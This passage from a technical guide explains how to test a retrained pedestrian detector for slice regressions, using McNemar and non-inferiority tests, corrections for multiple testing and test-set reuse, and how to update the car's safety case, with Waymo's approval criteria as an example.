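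Tests that each require the detector to find one particular person are easy to understand, but a large suite of them is unreliable if every test must pass. In the worked example, plain retraining misses about 2.5% of the people whom the deployed version finds. If the suite had 200 such tests, each with that chance of failing, a sound candidate would pass them all less than 1% of the time. Requiring a set number of passes, such as 190 out of 200, avoids this problem. Strict single-case tests are best kept for a few severe cases, such as a recorded collision.

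Running a detector on stored images is quick, so a team can run these tests every time. Simulated drives and track tests take longer, and the team may want to start with the slices most likely to have changed. *CASPER* (2026) does this for systems built on language models. It trains a model to predict failures from the old version's results, runs a few typical cases from each slice on the new version, and ranks the slices by how much the predicted failures change. A ranking like this is useful for ordering tests, but skipping the lowest-ranked slices would be risky. In the character-recognition experiment described earlier, accuracy fell sharply on the capital letter Z even though nobody had altered its labels.

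### Labels, versions and retired tests

Labelling errors have more effect in small slices. Among 400 wheelchair users, four wrong labels can shift recall by one percentage point. Labellers need written rules for unclear cases, such as somebody pushing an empty wheelchair, and should record the attributes that define the slices while drawing the boxes.

Correcting labels after a test can also favour one version. If a reviewer checks only the candidate's misses and removes the ones caused by bad labels, the candidate's recall rises, but such misses still count against the deployed version. Reviewers should check misses from both versions without knowing which version made them, and the team should then rescore both.

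Each version of the suite should record the images, labels, slice definitions, rules for matching boxes and method for setting the confidence threshold. When any of these changes, the team has to test the deployed model again, because its old scores are no longer comparable with the candidate's.

Test scenes can end up in the training data even when no file is in both sets. Two frames from the same second of video are nearly identical, so the team should assign whole drives to training or testing. Footage bought from a supplier may also contain scenes that the team already uses as tests.

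A team can retire a test when its labels are wrong and can't be repaired, when it uses a camera that no car in service has, or when somebody withdraws the requirement behind it, but not because models repeatedly fail it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to retire a test set, which becomes less reliable each time developers learn a result from it. The ease.ml/ci system tests every new model that developers submit and raises an alarm when a test set has reached its planned number of uses. The team then supplies a new test set, and the developers can use the old one to improve their models.

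### McNemar's test for one slice

The candidate version newly misses 36 wheelchair users and newly finds 16. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, estimates how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. It uses only the 52 people whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good at finding wheelchair users, each flip would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

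p = 2 × probability of 36 or more heads in 52 tosses ≈ 0.008

By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference.

Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. If the team compared 340 out of 400 with 320 out of 400 as though they came from two separate groups of people, the p-value would be about 0.06, and the same loss could be put down to chance.

The coin-toss model assumes the flips are independent. One wheelchair user filmed in 30 successive frames provides far less evidence than 30 different people, so the team should count each person once or treat each scene as a unit. The test also compares only these two trained models, so the team still needs the baseline from repeated training with different seeds.

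### Testing many slices at once

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm up to 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A team that tests 200 slices this way can expect about 10 alarms from a candidate that is no worse anywhere. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 1.25% for 4 slices and 0.025% for 200.

The wheelchair result, with its p-value of 0.008, raises an alarm if the team tests 4 slices but not if it tests 200, even though the number of wheelchair users missed is the same. With 200 slices, the correction lowers the threshold to 0.00025, and a slice with fewer than 13 flips cannot raise an alarm, even if the candidate newly missed 12 people and newly found nobody.

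This is a serious problem if the team releases every candidate that raises no alarm. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a harmful update with 512 test cases per slice. One slice dropped by slightly more than the tolerated limit, and all the others improved. The table shows how often each rule released the update.

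| Release rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless a corrected test detects harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Release if every measured drop is within the limit | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Release only if a test shows every drop is within the limit | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Adding slices weakened the first rule because the correction required stronger evidence of harm in each slice. The simulated drop was only a tenth larger than the limit, so it was hard to detect. A much larger drop would have been detected more often, but the less test data a slice has, the larger the drop that can go unnoticed.

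### The non-inferiority test

The last rule in the table uses a non-inferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The team chooses a margin, the largest drop it is willing to tolerate, and releases the candidate only if the data show that the real drop is smaller. A simple version calculates a lower bound on the change in recall:

lower bound = measured change − 1.645 × standard error

standard error = √(losses + gains − (gains − losses)² ÷ n) ÷ n

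Here *n* is the number of people in the slice, and 1.645 is the value that gives a one-sided error rate of 5%. The candidate passes if the lower bound is above minus the margin. For wheelchair users, the standard error is √(52 − 1) ÷ 400, or 1.8 points. The measured change is −5 points, so the lower bound is −7.9 points. The candidate fails unless the team is willing to accept a drop of nearly 8 points.

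The team should base the margin on the harm that a drop could cause, and it has to set the margin before seeing any results. In the worked example, 3 points is a natural margin for wheelchair users because a drop of that size would lower recall from 85% to the required minimum of 82%.

If release requires every slice to pass, the team doesn't need to correct for the number of slices. Zhang and colleagues prove this. A harmful candidate has a real drop larger than the margin in at least one slice. To be released, it must pass the test on that slice, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding slices can only make release less likely.

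If a candidate has to pass every test, good candidates will often fail when there are many slices. Suppose a sound candidate has a 95% chance of passing in each slice and the results are independent. It would pass all 4 slices 81% of the time, but all 200 less than once in 20,000 attempts. A team can therefore use non-inferiority tests for the few slices named in its requirements and McNemar's test to screen the rest. People should look at the images from any slice the screening flags, and should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a slice is safe.

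### What a small slice can prove

A detector that finds all 300 people in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. A detector that misses 1% of people would find all 300 about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. For any test without failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so 30 cases without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%.

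Testing requirements that allow some misses takes large slices too. To show with 95% confidence that recall among wheelchair users is above 82%, a version would have to find about 341 of the 400. The deployed version found 340, or 85%, which is just short of that. A team has to decide in advance whether "at least 82%" refers to the measured recall or to the lower bound, because the two rules can give opposite answers. The worked example uses the measured recall.

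The size of a slice also limits how small a margin a team can test. Suppose a new candidate newly missed 16 wheelchair users and newly found 16, which is typical of plain retraining in the example. Its recall would not have changed, but the lower bound on the change would be −2.3 points, so it would pass with a 3-point margin and fail with a 2-point margin. With the 3-point margin, a candidate whose true recall matched the deployed version's would still fail about a third of the time by chance. Reducing that to one in five would take about 550 wheelchair users, or about 4,900 with a 1-point margin.

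The method of calculating the lower bound also matters. Zhang and colleagues mostly use simulated data, but they also tried their gate on small networks that read handwritten digits. It rejected every candidate, including ones from a training run that had raised average accuracy. The gate tolerated a drop of 3 points per class and calculated the lower bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores within a known range. Each class had only 35 to 37 test cases. With 36 cases and a 5% error level, the inequality subtracts about 41 points from the measured change, so a class would have had to improve by about 38 points to pass. That was impossible because the networks were already right about 95% of the time.

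For the 3-point margin on wheelchair users, the corresponding formula gives a sample size of about 20,000 people instead of 550. The smaller number relies on a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate when a slice has few flips. Exact tests, available for some kinds of score, avoid both problems.

If a slice is too small, the team can collect more cases, for example by filming volunteers in wheelchairs on a closed track, though staged scenes may be easier than real ones. It can also merge similar slices, accept a wider margin if it can justify one, or keep the deployed version. Switching to a rule that releases the candidate unless harm is detected would make release more likely when there is less data.

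### Passing by chance when a test set is reused

Good wheelchair footage is expensive, so a team will want to use the same test set for many candidates. But the more candidates it tests, the more likely a harmful one is to pass by luck. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 candidates on the same data, all slightly worse than the tolerated limit. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. The team can also choose one candidate on separate development images and test only that one, or fix the order of testing in advance and stop at the first failure.

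Developers can also overfit a test set by using its results to choose their next change. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on the same 100 test cases and kept adjusting it in whichever direction had passed. The original model was already the best possible one, so every change made it worse. With no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. By the end, the model's measured ability to rank cases in the test set had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its true ability had fallen by 0.025 on average.

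This developer was deliberately exploiting the test set, which is a worst case. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), point out that real developers usually have a plan and adjust it only slightly after a test. Their remedy is to tell the developer only "approved" or "not approved" and to make the threshold for each approval stricter.

Renggli and colleagues use the same idea to calculate how large a test set must be. If developers see a pass or fail after each of 32 tests, there are 2³² possible sequences of results, and the next model could depend on any of them. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of this number. To check that accuracy exceeds a fixed minimum, within 5 points and with 99.99% reliability, ease.ml/ci needs 2,536 labelled cases if developers never see the results and 6,279 if they do. Checking to within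 1 point takes 63,381 and 156,956 cases, respectively.

Two shortcuts reduce the labelling when the old and new models mostly agree:

- If at most 10% of predictions change, comparing the two models to within 1 point takes about 29,000 cases for 32 tests with hidden results, and about 67,000 if developers see each pass or fail. Without that limit, the figures are about 267,000 and 642,000.
- Only the cases where the two models disagree need labels, because the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. This brings the work down to about 2,200 labels for each new model.

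In the worked example, the two versions give different results for only 581 of the 10,000 pedestrians. Labelling only the disagreements would be enough to count the flips but not to measure recall, because people whom both versions miss would stay unlabelled. The team would also need to know how many wheelchair users the images contain. The published conditions in ease.ml/ci cover only overall accuracy, so a team would have to apply the same calculations to each slice separately.

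Simple corrections for multiple testing can be too strict. Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who repeatedly retrained a model on new data, usually improving it, and submitted up to 15 updates for testing. A Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average. Better methods approved about five, partly by passing the error allowance of each approved update on to later tests.

Hiding test results from developers makes it harder for them to fix problems. Looking through the newly missed pedestrians, as advised earlier, would reveal much more than a single pass or fail result. A team can resolve this conflict by keeping two test sets. Developers can examine the open set as often as they like, and it includes the old fixes and incidents because they already know about them. People outside the development team run the sealed set and report only whether the candidate passed.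 Once developers look at images from the sealed set, those images belong in the open set.

### Small losses that add up

A slice may also lose a little recall in each release, within the permitted margin. Ten releases that each lose one point lower recall by ten points, even if every release passed its test. On a slice of 400 people, one point is four people, so nobody is likely to notice a single drop. A minimum recall eventually stops the decline, but it would let a slice fall from 95% to 82% first, and some slices have no minimum.

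Medical researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one approved before it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update could be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. The simulated company kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.

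They compared three approval policies in this scenario and in another where the proposed models improved, then repeatedly got worse and better. The table shows the final sensitivity.

| Each new model must be acceptable compared with | Models slowly getting worse | Models improving, then going up and down |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
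| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

When models slowly got worse, comparing each one with the last approved version let sensitivity and specificity each fall by about 7 points. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this decline. In the second scenario, later versions had become much better than the first, so a model compared only with the first could lose most of those gains and still pass. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both scenarios.

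A fixed reference version protects well against gradual losses only if the team raises the standard when the model improves. The team can do this separately for each slice by using the approved version with the best recall on that slice as the reference. It needs to store the complete model and its software so that it can score the old version on new test images. Choosing the version with the best measured recall introduces a small bias, because that result may be partly due to luck.

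Comparing each update with every earlier version slows progress a little. When Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a company that always proposed large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with this policy and 77.1% when updates were compared with the last version. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. In a simulation where the better model kept changing with the patient population, this policy averaged 68.7% and never updating averaged 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) raises the same problem. A car that moves from dry cities to snowy ones faces a similar change, so the team needs fresh test images as well as old versions.

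Error rates also add up over releases. If the team makes 12 releases on one test set and wants at most a 5% chance of any harmful release, it can limit the chance for each release to a twelfth of that, or about 0.42%. The number of wheelchair users needed for the 3-point margin then rises from about 550 to about 1,080.

### A complete release gate

The following gate combines these rules. It assumes that the sealed test set is new and that the team will use it for one release.

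1. Before scoring any candidate, write down the slices, their minimum recall, the margins and the error rate.
2. Train the candidate with several seeds and choose one model using development images. Set its confidence threshold on separate images, so that false alarms stay within the agreed limit, and then change nothing more.
3. Run the open suite of old fixes and incidents. Hold the candidate back if any group of tests falls below its required count.
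4. Run the candidate, the deployed version and the reference versions on the sealed set, and match their results person by person.
5. Check that measured recall meets the minimum in every slice that has one.
6. Check that the lower bound on the change in recall stays within the margin for every required slice, compared with both the deployed version and the reference version.
7. Check that the repaired slice has improved by more than chance would explain.
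8. Use McNemar's test to screen all other slices, with a threshold corrected for their number, and have people outside the development team look through the flips in the random sample. They can hold the candidate back because of what they find, but a clean screening cannot make up for a failure in an earlier step.
9. Release the candidate if it passes every step. Otherwise keep the deployed version and record the failure. A repaired candidate is a new attempt and needs new test data, or a share of an error allowance that the team planned in advance.

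In the worked example, the deployed version is also the reference version for every slice, and the candidate passes the open suite. The margins are invented. The repaired slice has no margin here because its recall has to rise.

| Slice | Minimum recall | Candidate's recall | Margin | Change in recall | Lower bound on change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight walkers | none | 95.5% | 1 point | +0.5 | +0.1 | Pass |
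| Night, dry road | none | 91% | 2 points | +1.0 | 0.0 | Pass |
| Night, wet road (repaired slice) | 80% | 85% | must improve | +15.0 | +12.3 | Pass |
| Wheelchair users | 82% | 80% | 3 points | −5.0 | −7.9 | Fail |

The team holds the candidate back, even though the repair succeeded and the overall gain is 125 people, because the candidate fails on wheelchair users in steps 5 and 6.

Keeping the deployed version still carries some risk, because it falls short of the requirement for wet roads at night. Zhang and colleagues' procedure always falls back on the existing model, but it guarantees only that no slice gets worse than that model by more than the margin. Whether cars should keep using the deployed version in those conditions is a separate decision. If managers can overrule the gate, they should record who did so and why. The next section covers Waymo's approval process as an example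 of how a company makes such decisions.

The team's next attempt has to detect at least 8 more wheelchair users without losing the gains on wet roads, for example by replaying wheelchair images during training. The team should also collect more examples of wheelchair users for the new sealed set. With only 400 examples, a candidate that restored recall to 85% would still fail the 3-point margin about a third of the time.

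## Updating the safety case when the model changes

A candidate version that passes the release gate still needs its own safety case. The team has to do a change impact analysis to decide which parts of the deployed version's argument to keep, recheck or rewrite.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) builds a safety case from claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the braking system is acceptably safe on public roads". Evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them to the claim. A claim that developers don't support is an assumption.

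The top claim is usually too broad to test, so developers divide it into a tree of narrower claims until each of the lowest ones has evidence. In the worked example, the top claim could rest on the claims that the team has listed the important hazards, that the brakes stop the car in time once the software reports a pedestrian, and that the detector meets its requirements. The detector claim would divide further, with separate claims for wet roads at night and for wheelchair users. All the recall claims depend on the assumption that the test images resemble the roads where people use the car.

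Many safety engineers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals" and pieces of evidence "solutions".

### Why retraining affects more than a code change

When an engineer changes the code for the sound a car makes as it brakes for a pedestrian, colleagues can trace which functions use that code and which safety claims depend on them. They can't narrow down the affected claims this way after retraining, because it usually changes most of the detector's parameters, and every detection depends on them. The team therefore has to reopen every claim whose evidence came from running the old detector, including claims about conditions the retraining wasn't meant to affect, such as pedestrians in daylight.

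Retraining can also invalidate evidence about components that nobody changed. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied a car with a learned controller and a separate monitor that triggers emergency action in dangerous situations. They found that further training could make the controller safer but the monitor less effective, sometimes enough to make the car less safe. Suppose the old controller makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10. If retraining halves the errors to 50, but removes mostly those the monitor would have caught and introduces some that it misses, the monitor might catch only 35, leaving 15.

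Some monitors detect unfamiliar images. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that combines a safety case with a monitor of this kind. If a team retrains the detector on wet-road images, those images are no longer unfamiliar to it, so the team would also need to recheck the monitor.

How much of the safety case a model change affects depends on what other components receive from the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an update may need only local checks if it keeps to the agreed interface, while a change to that interface can invalidate several claims about other components. It calls for principled rules to tell these cases apart. Assuming that the interface has stayed the same is risky, since retraining with a new random seed was enough to disrupt the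 driving policy in the stitching experiment described earlier.

### Tracing a change through the argument

Cârlan and colleagues note that two vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and UL 4600, require developers to analyse the impact of a change before updating the safety case. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues developed an algorithm for this analysis in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*. Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) call it GSN-IA in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*. The algorithm needs models of the system before and after the change, a list of the parts that engineers added, deleted or modified, the safety case, and trace links, each of which records that a goal or piece of evidence depends on a particular part of the system.

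The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts from the changed parts and follows dependencies in the system model to find related parts.
2. It uses the trace links to find the goals and evidence connected to all these parts.
3. It marks anything linked to a deleted part for revision, because the wording may refer to something that no longer exists.
4. It follows dependencies within the safety case from the elements it has found and marks these for rechecking. Their wording may still be right, but a goal may no longer hold or a piece of evidence may no longer be valid.
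5. It marks everything else for reuse.

Shahin and colleagues applied this to a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane. Their published example has ten safety case elements. When an engineer modified the visual warning, the algorithm marked two goals and three pieces of evidence for rechecking. When the general alarm component was modified, the algorithm marked seven elements. That component had no trace links of its own, but the visual and audio warnings were related to it. Neither change deleted anything, so no elements needed revision.

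Shahin and colleagues' version also analyses a whole family of products at once. The visual warning's five elements need rechecking only in cars that have a visual warning. A carmaker that puts the same detector into only some of its car models could use this to avoid rechecking the others. Shahin and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that the combined analysis produces the same result as analysing each product separately.

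Marking too many parts of a safety case for rechecking wastes time, but missing an affected part is dangerous. Kokaly and colleagues describe their earlier method as sound but not very precise, and give six ways to reduce unnecessary work by using knowledge about the change, the notation and the safety standard. These help little with a retrained detector, because the system model shows one modified part and every recall claim is linked to it. The algorithm gives the team a complete list of claims to recheck but doesn't identify which will fail.

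The links must also exist, because GSN-IA marks nothing in response to a new component that nobody has linked to the argument.

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes a simpler check for outdated evidence. Each piece of evidence carries a version number and a list of the inputs that produced it, with their versions. A program flags the evidence if any input has a newer version, much as programming tools decide which files to recompile. In the paper's example, an engineer merges two parts of a heavy vehicle's fuel-level estimation system. The program flags an analysis of the old software design, which the engineer might otherwise forget to repeat.

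For the pedestrian detector, the list of inputs for each recall figure would include the model, the test images, the confidence threshold and the rules for matching boxes. If the lists also covered indirect inputs, the tool would flag a braking simulation that had used the old detector's miss rate. Jaradat and his co-authors had not yet built the tool, so their paper gives no evidence of how much work it would save.

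### Keeping the argument and recalculating the risk

Drawing up a new argument for every candidate would be expensive. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template called ISCaP, in which the structure of the argument depends on the perception task and not on the particular model. The top claim sets a limit on the probability of a crash caused by a perception error. Below it are claims about hazardous misperception patterns, each of which combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern,

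risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation occurs, the misperception rate is how often the errors occur in it, and the crash rate is how often those errors lead to a crash. The total risk is the sum of the risks from all patterns, plus an allowance for crashes that no pattern covers. After retraining, only the error rates on individual frames have to be measured again, and a program can recalculate the rest.

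Salay and colleagues analyzed one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped car that its lidar-based detector misses. The tracking software loses an object after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more frames without braking could cause a crash. At ten frames a second, a hazardous approach therefore needs at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55. The team measured miss rates on daytime recordings from a small German city and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval.

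| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk. This is because the team had only 67 such frames, which puts the upper bound on the miss rate far above the measured rate, and not because the detector did worse in them. Testing as many crowded frames as ordinary ones, with the same measured miss rate, would cut the risk figure by nearly 90% without changing the detector.

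The final result is an upper limit of 2.2 in 10 million on the probability of a crash per frame. At ten frames a second, this limit would allow a crash about every 126 hours of driving, which is far too often to be safe. The real risk may be much lower, since the team assumed a stopped car at every junction and counted every sequence with 14 or more misses as a crash.

A small change in the detector can greatly change the estimated risk. If retraining raised the measured miss rate in ordinary scenes from 5.2% to 8%, the risk would increase more than sevenfold. A team that looked only at the miss rate might consider the change minor.

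#### What recalculation can miss

ISCaP's calculation assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed 6.7% of cars throughout the approach, the chance of a hazardous sequence would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times the figure for ordinary scenes. Retraining can change how long misses last as well as how often they occur, so a team should recheck this assumption for each candidate model instead of only updating the miss rates.

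A fixed structure can also leave out a slice that nobody knew about when the team designed it. ISCaP divides each driving situation by conditions that affect perception, such as crowding, and puts everything else into one ordinary category. If the pedestrian team had never listed wheelchair users as a separate condition, the structure might group them with daylight walkers. Recall for the combined group would rise from 94.5% to 94.7%, and the recalculated safety case would look slightly better even though the candidate finds fewer wheelchair users.

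ISCaP's allowance for crashes outside the listed patterns does not solve this problem. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a US list of crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. A crash with a wheelchair user at a crossing may well fall under a listed scenario, so the missing slice would not count towards the remaining 0.6%. They also recommend separating unusual cases from the ordinary category in future versions, but a team can do that only after somebody has found those cases, for example by looking through the negative flips.

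### Checking evidence automatically

ISCaP recalculates probabilities. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) goes further and expresses every piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula. It also tags the argument tree so that a program can search it for evidence that a change has made invalid. Its example is a camera-based emergency braking system for a factory vehicle.

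In the pedestrian example, one piece of evidence would become the formula "recall for wheelchair users is at least 82%". The deployed version satisfies the formula at 85% and the candidate fails it at 80%, so the program would identify the broken claim. GSN-IA would mark the claim for rechecking whether or not the new model broke it. Tags help with other changes. If the carmaker wanted to sell the car in a snowier country, the team could search for every claim with a weather tag.

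Automatic checks depend heavily on the test data. A formula can hold because the detector is good, or because the images are old, easy or wrongly labelled. The version check that Jaradat and his co-authors proposed would flag a changed test set, but it would miss an unchanged one that needed updating, for example because electric wheelchairs had become more common. ISCaP's test sets stay the same when the model changes, so rechecking takes little work. But a team that keeps choosing candidate models by their scores on the same images can overfit to those images, as described earlier.

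Data from cars in use can reveal some of these problems. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term "dynamic safety case", meaning a safety case that developers keep up to date throughout a system's life. Safety performance indicators are measurements from operation that can show when a claim no longer holds.

*CUBICS* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual components. The developers run a model in shadow mode, where it processes data in real cars without affecting how they drive. For each situation, such as a type of weather or lighting, the framework estimates how likely the model is to fail and how uncertain that estimate is. A team could use this to see that it has plenty of evidence for dry nights and very little for wet ones. But somebody still has to define the situations, so a group of cases that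 fits none of the definitions could go unnoticed.

### Doubts that a change has to answer

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues list reasons, called defeaters, why a claim might be false. For any change, developers have to support the claims that the change is suitable, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the organisation can manage further changes. The templates separate learned components from ordinary software because Bloomfield and colleagues assume that existing methods are adequate for ordinary software.

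The table shows some of the doubts about changes and the suggested responses.

| Doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Developers may be unable to trace a change in the model to a requirement | Do more testing, including regression tests |
| Choosing simulated test cases for a modified model is difficult | Review the original tests in light of the impact analysis |
| There may be no practical way to control what changes in the model | Start with a limited release and expand in stages |
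| Changes may be too frequent for the approval process | Use a separate monitor and set limits on permitted changes |

The responses do not always remove the doubt. In one of the report's examples, the safety case keeps the doubt about whether developers have tested a changed learned component well enough, because new tests may not settle it. This is more honest than deleting the doubt once a test has passed, but somebody then has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

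Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained model performs as well as the old one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against releasing an update just because its average benchmark score has improved. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system after changes to its core behaviour or to the hazards people face. Retraining is hard to classify this way in advance, because a small addition to the training data can greatly affect performance on a slice.

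*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a newer template specifically for systems that keep changing. It includes claims that compare a new version with the previous one, and it requires dated evidence with links to earlier versions. The comparison is useful only if the previous version was good enough. A candidate that only matched the deployed pedestrian detector on wet roads at night would still fail the requirement.

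Bloomfield and colleagues advise weighing the risk of releasing an update against the risk of leaving a known flaw in place. They also point out that a gradual release puts several versions on the road at once, so developers need to check that these interact safely.

### How Waymo approves a new version

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, says in *Safe to Deploy* that before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle type, it applies the same kind of analysis it used for its first driverless service.

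Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria for the review.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit a weakness, and the possible harm |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
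| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collision rates by severity, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
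| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, including the search for unknown ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Risks that remain after engineers have tried to reduce them |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in service |

Each method has an owner, who reports on the new version and proposes targets. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. The targets are set or reconfirmed before each evaluation begins.

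Reviewers consider the results together, and no criterion automatically decides the outcome. In a release gate, by contrast, every required slice has to pass. Reviewing the results together allows for evidence that a single number cannot capture, but it could also let good results elsewhere outweigh a loss in a small slice. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can still block a release or restrict one already on the road, and that both have happened.

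Approval also covers how the company releases the new version. The Safety Board can limit the conditions in which cars drive, their total mileage and how it is divided among cities, and can introduce the version gradually. These measures reduce the number of people exposed to any flaw the tests missed.

Reviewers may use driving data from a previously approved version as part of the evidence if its behaviour is still relevant, and they check whether predicted collision performance has got worse. Favarò and colleagues also describe an informal report of measurements that engineers compare from release to release to confirm that a change has had the intended effect. This report is not one of the twelve criteria.

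Waymo's safety case is mainly an argument that this approval process works, including for later software releases. A new version therefore needs new test results and a new decision, but not necessarily a new argument. This avoids much of the rewriting but makes the quality of each review especially important. Favarò and colleagues all work for Waymo, and they don't publish the targets or results for any particular version, so outsiders cannot check how strictly the company applies the criteria. The criterion for vulnerable road users also doesn't mention wheelchair users separately.

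### Updating the worked example

Suppose the safety case for the deployed pedestrian detector records that the detector falls short on wet roads at night, and drivers see a temporary warning not to rely on it in those conditions. The team would remove the warning if it released the candidate. The table shows the result of the impact analysis.

| Claim | Mark | Result for the candidate version |
|---|---|---|
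| The team has listed the important hazards | Reuse | Stands for now |
| The brakes stop the car in time once the software reports a pedestrian | Reuse | Stands |
| The new test images represent the roads where people use the car | Recheck | Holds |
| False alarms stay within the agreed limit | Recheck | Holds |
| Recall at night on wet roads is at least 80% | Recheck | Now holds, at 85% |
| Recall for wheelchair users is at least 82% | Recheck | Fails, at 80% |
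| The tracking software bridges short gaps in detection | Recheck | Not yet tested |
| Drivers know about the weakness on wet roads at night | Revise | Unnecessary after release |

The claim about hazards has no trace link to the detector, so GSN-IA would mark it for reuse. The team should still reopen it if the newly missed pedestrians include a group that nobody had considered. The top claim depends on the wheelchair claim, which fails, so the safety case does not support releasing the candidate.

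The simplest response is to hold back the candidate. The warning then stays in place, and because drivers may ignore it, the team has to judge whether it is still an adequate substitute for better detection.

Restricting use is difficult. Nobody can restrict a car to roads without wheelchair users. A driverless taxi company could keep its cars parked on wet nights, but people would still drive ordinary cars, and turning off automatic braking in those cars would remove a system that detects 70% of pedestrians in those conditions.

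The car could instead use its light and rain sensors to switch to the candidate on wet nights and use the deployed version otherwise. The safety case would need new claims that the sensors trigger the switch correctly and that the candidate finds enough wheelchair users on wet nights. If 24 of the 400 wheelchair users in the test set appeared in such scenes, the candidate would have to find all 24 for the test to show with 95% confidence that its recall there was above 82%.

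Retraining with more images of wheelchair users might fix the problem without a switch. But this would produce another new model, so the team would have to recheck every claim about the detector, including the wet-road claim that the candidate met. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests ranking such claims by their importance to safety and the cost of producing new evidence. In the worked example, the wheelchair claim would rank near the top, and its failure would have stopped the release before anyone needed to test the tracking software.

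## Regulators' rules for changed models, and recorded updates that went wrong

The release gate and the safety case are the team's own checks, and regulators and standards bodies add further rules. Depending on the product, a company may have to keep a record of an update, repeat part of its safety work, or get new approval before release.

### Rules for road vehicles

Several standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to a pedestrian detector in a car. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a chip that fails. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses people in the dark. A slice regression is this second kind of problem, because nothing in the car has malfunctioned. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to machine learning.

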